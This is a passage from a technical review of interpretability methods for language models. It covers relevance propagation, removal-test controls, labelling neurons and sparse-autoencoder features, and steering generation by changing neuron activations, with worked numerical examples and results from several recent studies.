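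Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of rows can produce refusal. Noise alone is an unlikely explanation, because a single method selected similar rows for related categories. In Qwen3-8B, the rows LRP selected for hate and crime overlapped by 45%.

However, counting rows may exaggerate the difference between the methods. In a gated MLP, each neuron has a row in the gate matrix and another in the up matrix, and setting either row to zero switches the neuron off. If one method picks the gate row and the other picks the up row, the two choices are counted as different even though they have the same effect. Measuring overlap by neuron would be more informative.

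The better method also depended on the model. Integrated gradients did better in 9 of 10 comparisons on the two smaller Llama models, while the methods split the categories evenly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B.

### What a successful removal establishes

Eswar and colleagues separate three properties that people often run together:

- Sufficiency means that changing the chosen parts produces the intended effect.
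- Specificity means that changing comparable random parts does not.
- Necessity means that the effect depends on these parts and cannot come about without them.

The refusal test supports sufficiency and specificity for LRP on Llama 3.1 8B but doesn't test necessity. An edit needs only the first two, provided that its side effects are acceptable. To claim that these rows are the model's refusal mechanism, one would also have to show that they are necessary, and the success of a largely different set of rows is evidence against that.

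Circuit researchers use "sufficient" differently, to describe a circuit that can perform the task with the rest of the model disabled. The refusal test leaves the rest of the model running, so it does not show that the chosen rows are sufficient in that sense.

### Objections to removal tests

#### Removal creates unnatural states

During training, a model never processes a zeroed token vector or runs with a third of its rows missing. The output may therefore collapse because the state is unusual, even if the removed parts didn't matter.

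The main reply is that both curves involve the same kind of damage, so subtracting one from the other should cancel it. Removing random or layer-matched components is a further check, and the refusal test also required the model to keep answering benign prompts. These controls make it hard to attribute the refusal result to general damage.

The cancellation is only partial, however. Removing rows with large outputs pushes the model further from its normal state than removing the same number of rows with small outputs. Perplexity also grows exponentially with the model's error, so equal damage on both sides doesn't fully cancel when one perplexity is subtracted from the other. The early part of a curve, where the model still works, is therefore more informative than the part after the model has collapsed.

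Another remedy is to retrain the model after each removal so that it can adapt to the missing parts. This takes a lot of compute for a large model, and the retrained model may solve the task in a new way. Replacing activations with values from a second prompt avoids retraining and keeps each value realistic by itself, but the combined activations may still form a state that no real prompt produces.

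#### Redundancy hides important parts

Suppose a logit is the larger of the contributions from parts A and B, plus the contribution from part C. A and B each contribute 6 and C contributes 1, so the logit is 7. Removing only A or only B leaves the logit at 7, while removing C lowers it to 6. Testing parts one at a time would therefore rank C first and make A and B appear to have no effect, even though removing both lowers the logit to 1.

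Removing parts in ranked order partly solves this problem because it tests larger and larger groups. A ranking of A, B, C gives the logits 7, 7 and 1, and the harm from removing both A and B appears at the second step. But if the ranking puts A near the top and B near the bottom, the curve stays flat for a long time, and A looks unimportant. Testing every possible group would reveal such effects, but $n$ parts form $2^n$ groups. A flat curve is therefore only weak evidence that the removed parts don't matter. A clear effect is good evidence that they do, provided that removing random groups doesn't produce the same effect.

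#### The result depends on the replacement value

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on every prompt, and each unit of activation adds 1 to the logit. Replacing the activation with zero lowers the logit by 5, but replacing it with its average changes nothing, so the neuron ranks near the top in the first test and last in the second. Both results are correct, since the neuron supports the output but carries no information about the prompt.

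Relevance compares an activation with zero, so a test that also replaces activations with zeros favors LRP over methods designed for a different comparison. Achtibat and colleagues chose the difference between the two curves partly because it is less sensitive to the replacement value than either curve alone. In this example the difference still depends on that value, which determines whether the neuron has any effect. The replacement should match the intended use. Zeros suit someone who plans to delete neurons, and values from a second prompt suit someone who wants to explain a difference between prompts.

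### Controls for a removal test

1. Write down whether the claim is about sufficiency, specificity or necessity before choosing the test.
2. Record both curves, with several points below 10% removal. Ignore differences between models that have already collapsed.
3. Run random, magnitude and activation rankings through the same procedure, and give each the same number of settings to try.
4. Match the number of removed parts in each layer with random parts, using at least three random draws. Compare the result with the unedited model as well as with the control.
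5. Choose the settings on one set of prompts and report results on another.
6. Repeat the test with a second replacement value, such as the average activation.
7. Remove parts in groups, and compare the groups that different ranking methods choose. In a gated MLP, count neurons and not rows.
8. Measure abilities that should stay the same, including mathematics and harmless prompts that resemble the target.
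9. Check open-ended answers with a judge that does not rely on the words used to compute the relevance.
10. Run everything on the model that the conclusion is about, because the best ranking method changes from one model to another.

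## Reading concepts in the residual stream

A removal test can show that a neuron matters for an answer, but not what the neuron represents. To find that out, researchers look at the texts that activate the neuron and the tokens it makes more likely.

### Reading one MLP neuron

Achtibat and colleagues combine both kinds of evidence in a short procedure:

1. Run the model on a large collection of texts and keep those that activate the neuron most. This step is known as activation maximization.
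2. Run LRP on each of these texts, starting from the neuron's activation instead of a logit. The tokens with the highest relevance are the ones that activated the neuron.
3. Multiply the neuron's row of the second MLP matrix by the model's final matrix. This vocabulary projection gives one number per token, which is positive for tokens that the neuron promotes.

The second step is necessary because words much earlier in the text can make a neuron active at a given token. The third step is direct logit attribution for every token at once, without the neuron's activation, so it doesn't depend on the prompt.

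Achtibat and colleagues tried this on Phi-1.5, a small language model, with the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which the model completes with "Arctic". Using AttnLRP, they found that, outside the first three layers, the most relevant neurons were mostly in the middle of the model, and neuron 3948 in layer 17 stood out. The Wikipedia summaries that activate it most are about cold, such as one that says January is the coldest month, at about −6 °C. Its vocabulary projection is 1.07 for "freezing", 0.76 for "Arctic", 0.55 for "skiing" and 0.39 for "Rudolph". Both the summaries and the tokens it promotes fit the label "cold", and the tokens suggest that it covers cold places, winter sports and animals as well as temperatures.

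For the prompt "Children love to eat sugar and", the most relevant neuron was neuron 5687 in layer 18, which promotes words for candy and sweetness. Changing neurons like this one also changes what the model writes, as the next section describes.

A few texts and tokens don't show how often a neuron is active on unrelated text. The strongest activations may also differ in kind from the weaker ones. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts a feature's activations into 20 bins by strength and samples 100 texts from the whole range.

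A neuron in a gated MLP can have a large negative activation, which suppresses the tokens that the neuron's row would otherwise promote. Arora and colleagues therefore collect the texts with the most negative activations as well as those with the most positive ones.

### Concept Relevance Propagation

This way of reading neurons comes from work on image classifiers. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, introduced a method that restricts the backward pass to chosen units. At the chosen layer, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) sets the relevance of all other units to zero and then continues as usual:

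$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, m_j\, R_j ,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ to unit $j$, $z_j$ is that unit's total, and $m_j$ is 1 for a chosen unit and 0 for any other.

In the two-layer example at the start, the hidden neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ had relevances of 8 and −3. Restricting the pass to $h_1$ gives the inputs relevances of 12 and −4, and restricting it to $h_2$ gives them −2 and −1. Ordinary LRP gives only the sums over both neurons, 10 and −5. CRP thus shows which inputs a unit's relevance came from, and the input relevances still add up to the relevance of the unit.

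#### Choosing examples by relevance

Achtibat and colleagues also chose example images by relevance instead of activation, which they call relevance maximization. In one image classifier, several filters (units that detect the same pattern anywhere in an image) responded to a watermark on photos of safes. The images that activated these filters most suggested that they detect white strokes, while the images in which the filters were most relevant showed white strokes specifically in written characters.

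The researchers then looked for other classes in which one of these filters, number 361, was relevant, and found similar watermarks on photos of whistles, mops and can openers. The same filter also helped the classifier recognize a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so removing it to fix the watermark problem could damage legitimate uses. A label based on only one of these classes would have been an incomplete description of the filter.

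Units that are active on the same images can also have opposite effects. Four other filters responded to buttons and keys, so they would have looked redundant from their activations alone. But for a photo of a remote control, the filters for round buttons had positive relevance and the filter for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed.

In a user study with 25 people per method, participants judged whether a black border around an image had influenced a classifier. With CRP, they recognized a real influence 89% of the time and correctly ruled one out 73% of the time. With Grad-CAM, the next best method, the rates were 75% and 53%. With integrated gradients, they were 54% and 50%, about the same as guessing, yet participants using it were the most confident. The study is good evidence that examples help people read an explanation, but it tested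 only one conspicuous artifact in images.

Researchers still use CRP on convolutional networks. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies it to a network that takes DNA sequences as input, to compare which bases feed into the same unit when the network makes predictions for different cell types. For language models, the procedure above returns to choosing texts by activation. Texts can also be chosen by relevance, but the user then has to pick an output to explain for each one.

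### Directions in the residual stream

Single entries of the residual stream, like those of an MLP's output vector but unlike MLP neurons, need not have a meaning of their own. In a model with RMSNorm, once the normalization gains are folded into the weight matrices, one could rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match. The model's outputs would stay the same, but the values of the stream's entries would change.

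A concept such as "cold" may therefore correspond to a direction that involves thousands of entries. To score directions, write the residual-stream vector $h$ at one position as a weighted sum of directions $d_i$ plus an error $e$. If $g$ is the propagation coefficient of $h$, the relevances follow from multiplying out the dot product:

$$h = \sum_i z_i d_i + e , \qquad R_i = z_i\,(d_i \cdot g) , \qquad R_e = e \cdot g .$$

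The directions usually come from an SAE. Its encoder computes the weights $z_i$, most of which are zero, and its decoder stores the directions. Many SAEs also add a constant vector, which gets its own share of the relevance. The backward pass already provides $g$, so scoring another feature takes only one more dot product.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues use the same product for transcoders, which approximate an MLP layer with a sum of feature directions. They hold attention weights, normalization and activation functions constant, so their $g$ is close to the $g$ of constant-attention LRP.

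#### The ranking depends on the dictionary

Suppose $h = (3, 1)$ and $g = (1, 2)$, so the total relevance is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. The table shows how this total is split under three dictionaries, all of which rebuild $h$ exactly.

| Directions | Weights | Relevances |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 and 1 | 3 and 2 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 2 and 1 | 2 and 3 |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 1) | 4 and 1 | 4 and 1 |

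The direction (1, 0) ranks first in the first row, which uses the plain coordinates, and last in the second. Its relevance is 3, 2 or 4, depending on the row, because the other direction changes how much of (1, 0) is needed to rebuild $h$.

Every row adds up to 5, so conservation can't show which dictionary is right. Removal tests can't either, because if the rest of the network is linear, subtracting $z_i d_i$ from $h$ lowers the output by exactly $R_i$ in all three cases. A concept ranking therefore depends on the dictionary, and the choice of dictionary needs its own justification.

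The ranking also depends on the size of the dictionary. A larger SAE may split one feature into several, such as separate features for cold weather and cold places. If a feature with relevance 4 becomes two with relevance 2 each, both may rank much lower even though the model hasn't changed. In absorption, a specific feature activates instead of a general one on some inputs that the general one should cover, so the general one gets no relevance there. Arora and colleagues cite these problems as further reasons to use MLP neurons.

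A feature's relevance also depends on the propagation rules used to compute $g$. A feature that affects the output only through the attention weights gets zero relevance if the rules treat those weights as constants, but it can receive relevance under AttnLRP.

#### Tracing a feature back to the prompt

The user can find the tokens that activated a feature by continuing the backward pass through the SAE's encoder. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) does this with ordinary gradients for language models in clinical neuroscience. It multiplies each feature's attribution by the encoder's gradient, then by that layer's gradient with respect to the input tokens. Using LRP instead of gradients, one feature at a time, would be CRP with an SAE feature in place of an image filter.

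### Relevance in the reconstruction error

An SAE doesn't rebuild the residual stream exactly, and a small error can have a lot of relevance. Suppose the vector (3, 1) has a total relevance of 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, and the SAE rebuilds it as (3, 0.5). The error (0, 0.5) has only 2.5% of the vector's squared length, but its relevance is 0.5 × 2 = 1, or 20% of the total. SAE training usually penalizes the size of the error, not its relevance. This may be why the SAE circuits for subject–verb agreement failed without the residual stream's error terms.

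Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) show in *ReSAE* that the dictionary with the smaller error isn't always more useful. They trained two kinds of SAE on four layers of Pythia-1.4B. The standard kind reconstructed the full activations. For layers after the first, the other kind reconstructed only what an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) could not predict from the previous selected layer.

The second kind captured 78% to 86% of the variance in the activations, compared with 82% to 90% for the standard kind. But when Poduval and colleagues replaced the activations of all four layers with reconstructions computed from an unmodified run, the second kind preserved the model's predictions better at every sparsity level. With 320 active features per token, it gave a cross-entropy of 2.40, against 2.26 for the intact model (lower is better). When errors could accumulate from layer to layer,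 the second kind was better at 160 and 320 features, but the standard kind was better at the lowest feature counts.

A feature ranking should be reported with the relevance of the SAE's reconstruction error. If the error's relevance exceeds that of the top features, the named concepts explain only part of the output. Replacing the stream with an SAE reconstruction that lacks one feature also removes the error, so a removal test done this way measures both effects together. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) avoids this by subtracting the chosen features' contributions from the original stream, which leaves the error in place.

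### When a feature is active and what it does

Most automatic labels come from a language model that summarizes the texts that activate a feature most strongly. Such a label describes when the feature is active, but not necessarily what it does.

In Gemma-2-2B, Golimblevskaia and colleagues found a transcoder feature in layer 21 that is active on "on" and certain verbs but mainly produces phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". Neuron 8079 in layer 23 of Llama 3.1, part of the state-capital circuit, is a similar case. Its automatic description is about the word "is" in sentences on state capitals, but its effect is to make the model name the capital instead of the state.

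Even the conditions that activate a feature can be hard to identify from highlighted text. Another Gemma feature, in layer 12, activates on many kinds of entities that seem to have nothing in common. Golimblevskaia and colleagues traced its activation back through the attention heads and found that the text had already mentioned each entity or marked it with words such as "the", "this" or "former".

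Some features respond to several unrelated patterns. Golimblevskaia and colleagues grouped each feature's activating texts by the earlier features and attention heads that contributed to the activation. Features in the first layer of Gemma-2-2B averaged about 1 group, while those in layer 7 averaged 4.5. The exact number depends on the clustering settings, and some groups may be variants of one meaning. Still, a label based on a feature's top activating texts may describe a different meaning from the one in the prompt under study. Comparing the relevant tokens in the prompt with those in the example texts helps detect this mismatch.

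#### Reading features from the weights

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) interprets SAE features without using any texts. It treats each feature as a pair of vectors: an encoder column, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder row, which the feature adds to the residual stream. Multiplying the encoder column by the token embeddings shows which input tokens tend to activate the feature. Multiplying the normalized decoder row by the unembedding matrix shows which output tokens the feature promotes.

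They call a feature semantic if its strongest tokens form a coherent group. The top 10 tokens must be similar in spelling and in embedding, and the feature's effect must fall mainly on a few tokens. On average, about 24% of the features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B passed when they used the output projection. These percentages partly reflect the definition, because each cutoff is the median of one layer two-thirds of the way through the model. The pattern across layers is more informative:

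- In both Gemma models, which use the same matrix for input and output tokens, the share was high in the first and last layers and low in the middle.
- In Llama 3.1 8B, which uses separate matrices, the output projection found almost no semantic features in the early layers and more than 50% in the last one. The input projection found many at the start and almost none after the first third.

A vocabulary projection can fail because the user chose the wrong side, input or output. For example, an early feature in Llama may be easy to interpret as a detector of input tokens even though its list of output tokens is unreadable.

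Liu and Deng tested the output labels by removing one feature at a time on the text that activated it most. They compared each semantic feature with a non-semantic one from the same layer, with a decoder row of the same length and active at the same position. Removing the semantic feature had the larger effect on the logit of its own top token in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 logits, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the non-semantic features. The projection therefore predicts a real effect, at least where the feature is most active.

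Features without coherent tokens may still steer attention. Liu and Deng found such features by multiplying the decoder rows by the next layer's query and key matrices. Query features make a position attend to a few specific targets, while key features attract attention from many positions. Removing a query feature changed the attention pattern a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a matched feature, depending on the model and layer. For key features, the ratio was 9 to 37. The label for such a feature needs to describe how it directs attention, because a list of words would not explain its role.

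### Vocabulary labels that depend on the context

A vocabulary projection applies the final matrix to a direction from an earlier layer, as if no layers came in between. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Reference Frames*, measured how much this matters. For a token $v$ and a particular state of the residual stream after layer $\ell$, they compute the direction that raises the token's logit fastest, relative to the average logit:

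$$b_\ell(v) = J_\ell^{\top}\,(w_v - \bar w) .$$

Here $w_v$ is the token's row of the final matrix, $\bar w$ is the average row, and $J_\ell$ contains the derivatives of the remaining layers and the final normalization. Gu and colleagues call $b_\ell(v)$ the lexical readout. Halfway through OLMo3-7B, the readout differed by an average of 75 degrees from the direction a plain vocabulary projection uses. Four layers before the output, the difference was still at least 41 degrees.

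The readout for the same token changes from text to text, so a better fixed direction wouldn't solve the problem. Let $\kappa$ be the average cosine between a token's readouts in different texts. The average cosine between any fixed direction and these readouts can't exceed $\sqrt{\kappa}$. In the middle layers, this limit was 0.30 for SmolLM3-3B and 0.35 for OLMo3-7B. The limit applies to every feature label that comes from a fixed projection, so such a label is a rough guide to what a middle-layer feature does in a particular prompt.

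#### Reading through the remaining layers

Lexical reference frames read a state by running it through the model's remaining layers with limited access to the rest of the text. At order 0, a typical attention output, estimated from ordinary text, replaces the real one. At order 1, the position can attend to earlier positions, but those positions can't exchange any more information. Each higher order allows one more round of attention, and with no limit on the order, the reading is the model's actual output.

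The table compares these readings with those from the logit lens, which applies the final matrix to every layer, and the Jacobian lens, which averages the derivatives over many texts. The divergence from the model's output is in nats, averaged over layers, and lower is better.

| Reading | SmolLM3-3B: divergence | Same top token | OLMo3-7B: divergence | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 29.06 | 4% | 5.66 | 15% |
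| Jacobian lens | 7.51 | 14% | 6.19 | 13% |
| Order 0 | 0.87 | 64% | 0.93 | 64% |
| Order 1 | 0.16 | 86% | 0.15 | 86% |

A higher-order frame agrees with the output partly because it performs more of the model's remaining computation, so good agreement doesn't mean that the answer was already in the state. Order 0 is a better guide to what the state contains because it can't add any more information from the prompt.

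#### What this means for relevance

Like the lexical readout, LRP's propagation coefficient $g$ depends on the prompt and the target token, but it uses LRP's rules instead of the plain gradient. Computing $d_i \cdot g$ for several candidate tokens therefore gives a feature a vocabulary label specific to that prompt. This requires one backward pass per token.

Gu and colleagues found reasons for caution, though they tested plain gradients rather than LRP. In the two models, the dot product of the readout with the state correlated with the token's logit at only 0.10 and 0.02. Normalization nearly cancels this product, which is gradient times input. LRP avoids that problem but still approximates the later layers with a linear function.

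They also removed what single layers, attention blocks and MLPs had written at one position and measured the change in the predicted token's logit. For whole layers, the predictions from order-1 frames correlated with this change at 0.88 and 0.90, compared with 0.62 and 0.68 for the gradient estimate and 0.08 and 0.14 for direct logit attribution. The gradient estimate did worse than frames mostly on MLP outputs, to which later layers respond less linearly than to attention outputs. Frames need additional forward computation for every component they score, so they suit a short list of candidates better than a search over all neurons.

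#### Reading and writing directions differ

The best direction for measuring a token's logit differs from the best direction for promoting that token alone. Suppose token A's logit is $h_1$ and token B's is $h_1 + h_2$. The gradient of B's logit is (1, 1), and a step of that size raises A's logit by 1 and B's by 2. A step of (0, 1) raises B's logit by 1 and leaves A's unchanged.

Gu and colleagues compute the second kind of direction with a pseudo-inverse of $J_\ell$. Small steps along it raised the intended token more than any other token in 98% of cases in SmolLM3-3B and 100% in OLMo3-7B, compared with 56% and 79% for steps along the readout. A direction with high relevance is therefore a good candidate for explaining an output, but adding more of it may also promote related tokens.

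### Evidence that a label is right

Golimblevskaia and colleagues score labels with four tests, using a language model as the judge. Applied to neuron 3948 and the label "cold", they would ask the following:

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Can someone who knows only the label write texts that activate the neuron? |
| Responsiveness | Do texts about cold activate it more than random texts do? |
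| Purity | Is it active mainly on texts about cold, or on others too? |
| Faithfulness | Does changing its activation move the output toward or away from cold things? |

The first three tests concern when the neuron is active, and the last concerns what it does. A label can pass some of these tests and fail others. Golimblevskaia and colleagues built labels from the weights alone, then kept only the tokens that activated the feature when the model processed them. These labels usually scored higher on clarity and responsiveness than labels based on the texts that activated the feature most, but lower on purity, probably because many features also depend on context. Only 25% of the features in Llama-3.2-1B and 33% in Gemma-2-2B received such a label, compared with 59% in GPT-2 Small.

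Faithfulness was low for every labeling method tested, perhaps because the features are redundant, so changing one has little effect. A failed faithfulness test for a single feature is therefore weaker evidence against its label than a failed purity test. Changing a group of related features is a fairer test.

Another test is to predict numbers from the label, as ADAG does for groups of neurons. The scores vary too much to rely on a single source of labels. For the "state" group in the Texas circuit, predictions from an expert's description of its effect on the output had a correlation of 0.48 with the true values, while those from the automatic description reached 0.81. For the inputs of the "say Austin" group, the expert's description scored 0.67 and the automatic one 0.44.

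A group's label can also fail to fit some of the neurons in it. In the same circuit, Arora and colleagues' "Dallas" group consists of one neuron that responds mainly to Houston and another that responds to various places in Texas. The "say Austin" group includes a neuron for words ending in "un". Changing a whole group can still have the predicted effect, but that supports the label only for the group as a whole.

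The most convincing evidence comes from predicting an intervention's effects before running it. For a "cold" feature, researchers should predict which tokens will become less likely when the feature is removed and which will be unaffected. They should then compare the result with the effect of removing a feature of similar strength that is active at the same position, as in Liu and Deng's tests. With an SAE, repeating the analysis with a second dictionary trained separately on the same layer also helps. If a feature for cold also has high relevance in the second dictionary, the finding is less likely to be an artifact of the first.

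## Steering generation by changing neuron activations

If a neuron's label is right, changing the neuron's activation should change what the model writes in a predictable way. Achtibat and colleagues tested this on Phi-1.5 with the prompt "Ice bears live in the", which the model had completed with "Arctic". They switched off neuron 3948, the "cold" neuron that contributes to this answer, and strongly amplified neuron 5687 in layer 18, which promotes words for sweets. The model then continued the prompt with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying neuron 4104 in layer 17, which responds to dryness, thirst and sand, changed the answer to "desert".

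The candy-store sentence is fluent, but it is a single example. It also came from two changes made together, so it doesn't show whether the cold neuron had to be turned off. Achtibat and colleagues did not measure how often such edits succeed, whether longer texts stay fluent or what else changes in the model. Side effects can be large. When Eswar and colleagues made a model refuse requests, it became worse at mathematics.

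Amplifying neuron 5687 adds more of its row to the residual stream, which pushes the stream toward candy words on any prompt, so some effect was to be expected. It is less clear whether the model can include the new concept and still write a sensible answer.

### Relevance and steering effect

Achtibat and colleagues found the sweetness neuron using their prompt about children and sugar, which already involves sweets. The same neuron may have had little relevance on the ice-bear prompt. A neuron that is inactive on a prompt has relevance 0 there, even if activating it would strongly change the output.

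To predict the effect of steering, the user should multiply the propagation coefficient by the intended change instead of by the current activation. If $\rho$ is a neuron's coefficient and $\delta$ the change in its activation, the logit changes by about

$$\Delta f \approx \rho\,\delta .$$

Here are three neurons with the effects that this formula predicts:

| Neuron | Activation | Coefficient | Relevance | Effect of switching it off | Effect of adding 4 |
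|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.5 | 4 | −4 | +2 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | +6 |
| C | 2 | −1 | −2 | +2 | −4 |

Neuron A has the highest relevance and is the right one to switch off to lower the logit. Neuron B is three times as effective as A for adding a concept, but its relevance doesn't indicate that it could help.

The coefficient for B comes from the same backward pass. It describes how later layers respond to the neuron's output, so it exists even when that output is zero. Software that keeps only the product of activation and coefficient loses this information.

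The intended change also has to be realistic. If B never exceeds 0.5 on ordinary text, raising it to 4 puts the model in a state that did not occur in training, and the linear estimate is unlikely to hold. A change of 0.5 would add only 0.75 to the logit. One way to choose a realistic change is to measure the neuron's activation on prompts where the model already shows the desired behavior. The product is then the same as the RelP score, with those prompts as the comparison.

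### Distributed Sparse Interventions

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, build a steering method on this product. Their method, DSI, makes a model perform a task that the prompt does not mention. Given only the word "Ecuador" in a question-and-answer format, for example, the model should reply "Quito". DSI works in four steps:

1. **Measure activation differences.** Run the model on 100 prompts that contain ten solved examples and on 100 prompts that contain none. For each neuron, subtract the average activation without examples from the average with them.
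2. **Compute the LRP-modified gradient.** On the prompts without examples, start from the logit of the correct answer and average each neuron's propagation coefficient.
3. **Select neurons.** Multiply the two numbers for each neuron and keep the $n$ neurons with the largest products.
4. **Refine the changes.** Adjust the strength of each change, and exchange neurons where this helps, to raise the correct logit further without ever changing more than $n$ neurons.

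In symbols, the score in the third step is

$$e_i = \bar\rho_i\,\big(\bar a_i^{\,\text{ten examples}} - \bar a_i^{\,\text{no examples}}\big) .$$

The LRP rules are the identity rule for activation functions, the half rule for gated MLPs and for the product of attention weights and values, and a rule that treats the scale in RMSNorm as constant.

In the fourth step, each neuron has a factor $s_i$ that multiplies its activation difference. The factors start at 1 for the selected neurons and 0 for all others. ZeroFPR, an optimizer designed for problems with a limit on the number of nonzero values, then adjusts the factors for up to 50 iterations. It runs ten times from slightly different starting points to reduce the risk of a poor solution. Many of the final neurons were not in the first selection. This step uses the correct answers to the training prompts, so DSI is closer to fine-tuning a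 few dozen numbers than to ranking neurons with a backward pass.

The "neurons" here are the entries of each attention head's output at the last token position, before the model projects that output into the residual stream, rather than MLP neurons. Qwen3 8B has 147,456 of them, Llama 3.2 3B has 86,016 and Gemma 3 4B has 69,632. Rotating the value vectors would change these entries and their relevance without changing the model's behavior. The same intervention that changed one entry could then change all 128 or 256 entries of the head. The small number of neurons changed in steering therefore depends on the coordinates in which the model happens to store its head outputs, and individual neurons need not have a meaning.

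#### Results on twelve short tasks

Ernst and colleagues tested DSI on those three instruction-tuned models with 12 tasks. Six are abstractive, meaning that the answer is not in the prompt:

- naming a country's capital
- naming the company behind a product
- translating an English word into French
- putting a verb in the past tense
- capitalizing a word
- judging the sentiment of a short text

The other six tasks are extractive, such as picking the fruit from a list that also contains two animals, or picking the middle word of three. The test used up to 200 new prompts per task and scored only the first token of each answer.

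Without intervention, average accuracy was between 0.01 and 0.28, depending on the model and the kind of task. In the latest version of the work, changing 64 neurons, less than 0.1% of those available in each model, raised it to between 0.86 and 0.98. DSI often matched or beat a prompt with ten solved examples. A plain instruction such as "Name the capital of this country" is more practical, since an instruction-tuned model can usually follow it without examples or optimization.

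On Qwen3 8B, changing more neurons sometimes gave worse results on capitals and French translation. The chosen neurons were spread over many heads, mostly in the middle and later layers, which is a reason not to restrict the search to one layer in advance.

#### How much LRP contributes

An earlier version of the work includes a detailed ablation. In that version, the full method averaged 0.72 to 0.98 at 64 neurons. The columns in this table add one part of the method at a time. The two variants without refinement use the same strength factor for all neurons, chosen from a wide range.

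| Average accuracy with 64 neurons | Plain gradient | LRP gradient | LRP gradient and refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, abstractive | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3, abstractive | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3, abstractive | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.2, extractive | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3, extractive | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3, extractive | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.97 |

In these results, only refinement contributes consistently, although Ernst and colleagues write that both parts do. Replacing the plain gradient with LRP clearly helps in two settings, makes little difference in two and lowers accuracy by 6 to 8 percentage points in the other two. Averaged over all six, LRP adds about 3.5 points and refinement about 19. With only 8 neurons, LRP adds about 2 points and refinement about 26. In one setting, the plain gradient alone beats the full method.

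The ablation also doesn't test refinement starting from neurons selected by plain gradients, the most important comparison for LRP. The optimizer can swap neurons, so it might correct a worse starting set. It is therefore unclear how much worse the full method would perform without LRP.

#### Why the first estimate falls short

A propagation coefficient predicts that the correct logit will rise by the same amount for every added unit of activation. Ernst and colleagues tested this on the English–French task in Llama 3.2 3B, using the 16 neurons with the highest predicted effects. Activating some of these neurons lowered the correct logit, although LRP predicted a rise. For others, the logit changed nonlinearly as the strength increased. When the researchers changed two neurons together, each had a different best strength, so no single factor could be ideal for both.

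Neurons interact because a transformer multiplies activations and applies nonlinear functions between layers. Ernst and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes $x^2$ by multiplying two copies of $x$. When $x$ is 3, the output is 9. Adding 1 to $x$ raises the output by 7, and adding 2 to only one copy raises it by 6. Making both changes gives (3 + 1 + 2) × (3 + 1) = 24, an increase of 15, which is 2 more than the sum of the separate effects.

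The gradient at the starting point predicts an increase of 6 for each change, or 12 in total. If the user makes the second change and then recomputes the gradient, the predicted increase for the first change rises from 6 to 8. Working in steps therefore gives a total of 14, which is closer to the true increase.

LRP does worse than the gradient in this example. The half rule predicts an increase of only 3 for each change, because it is exact for setting $x$ to zero, not for adding to it. Rules that suit removal tests are therefore not necessarily the best for steering, which may be one reason why LRP sometimes selected worse neurons than the plain gradient did.

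#### From one word to a whole answer

An intervention that produces the right first token can still ruin longer text. Ernst and colleagues applied the past-tense intervention to 32 neurons in Qwen3 8B and asked the model whether Annie Ernaux's books are good. It used the past tense but no longer answered the question, and kept repeating "I started reading the book in 15 pages".

They suspected that the intervention combined two operations, since turning "publish" into "published" requires copying the word and changing its tense. To separate the two operations, they ran DSI on a pure copying task, chose 2,048 neurons and looked for overlap with the original 32.

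| Neurons changed in Qwen3 8B | Accuracy on past tense | Accuracy on copying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| All 32 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| The 23 shared with copying | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| The other 9 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The 23 shared neurons make the model copy. Steering with only the other 9 made its answer about Ernaux fluent again, and the answer described the books' reception, but in other examples the model sometimes failed to use the past tense. For French translation in Llama 3.2 3B, the same analysis split 16 neurons into 11 for copying and 5 others. Steering with only those 5 often failed to switch the language or produced a mixture of English and French. The split identifies the cause of the repetition, but the remaining neurons are too weak to give reliable control.

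### Open-ended steering on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a more demanding test. The steered model must answer an ordinary instruction while working a given concept into its answer. The concepts are descriptions of SAE features, such as "references to candy and confectionery products". There are 500 for each layer tested in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

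A language model judges each answer on three scales from 0 to 2: how well it includes the concept ($c$), how well it responds to the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it is ($f$). The overall score is their harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f} ,$$

and is zero if any of the three is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A fluent text about candy that ignores the instruction has ratings of 2, 0 and 2, so it scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. An unsteered answer that never mentions the concept also scores 0.

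Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering always made answers less relevant to the instruction, and that too much steering in earlier layers also weakened the concept. They therefore tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions and calculated the score on five others.

#### DSI on AxBench

To apply DSI to whole answers, Ernst and colleagues averaged activations over the tokens of each example answer and compared answers with and without the concept. The refinement step increased the probability of the example answers with the concept instead of raising a single logit. During generation, they applied the same changes at every position except the first special token.

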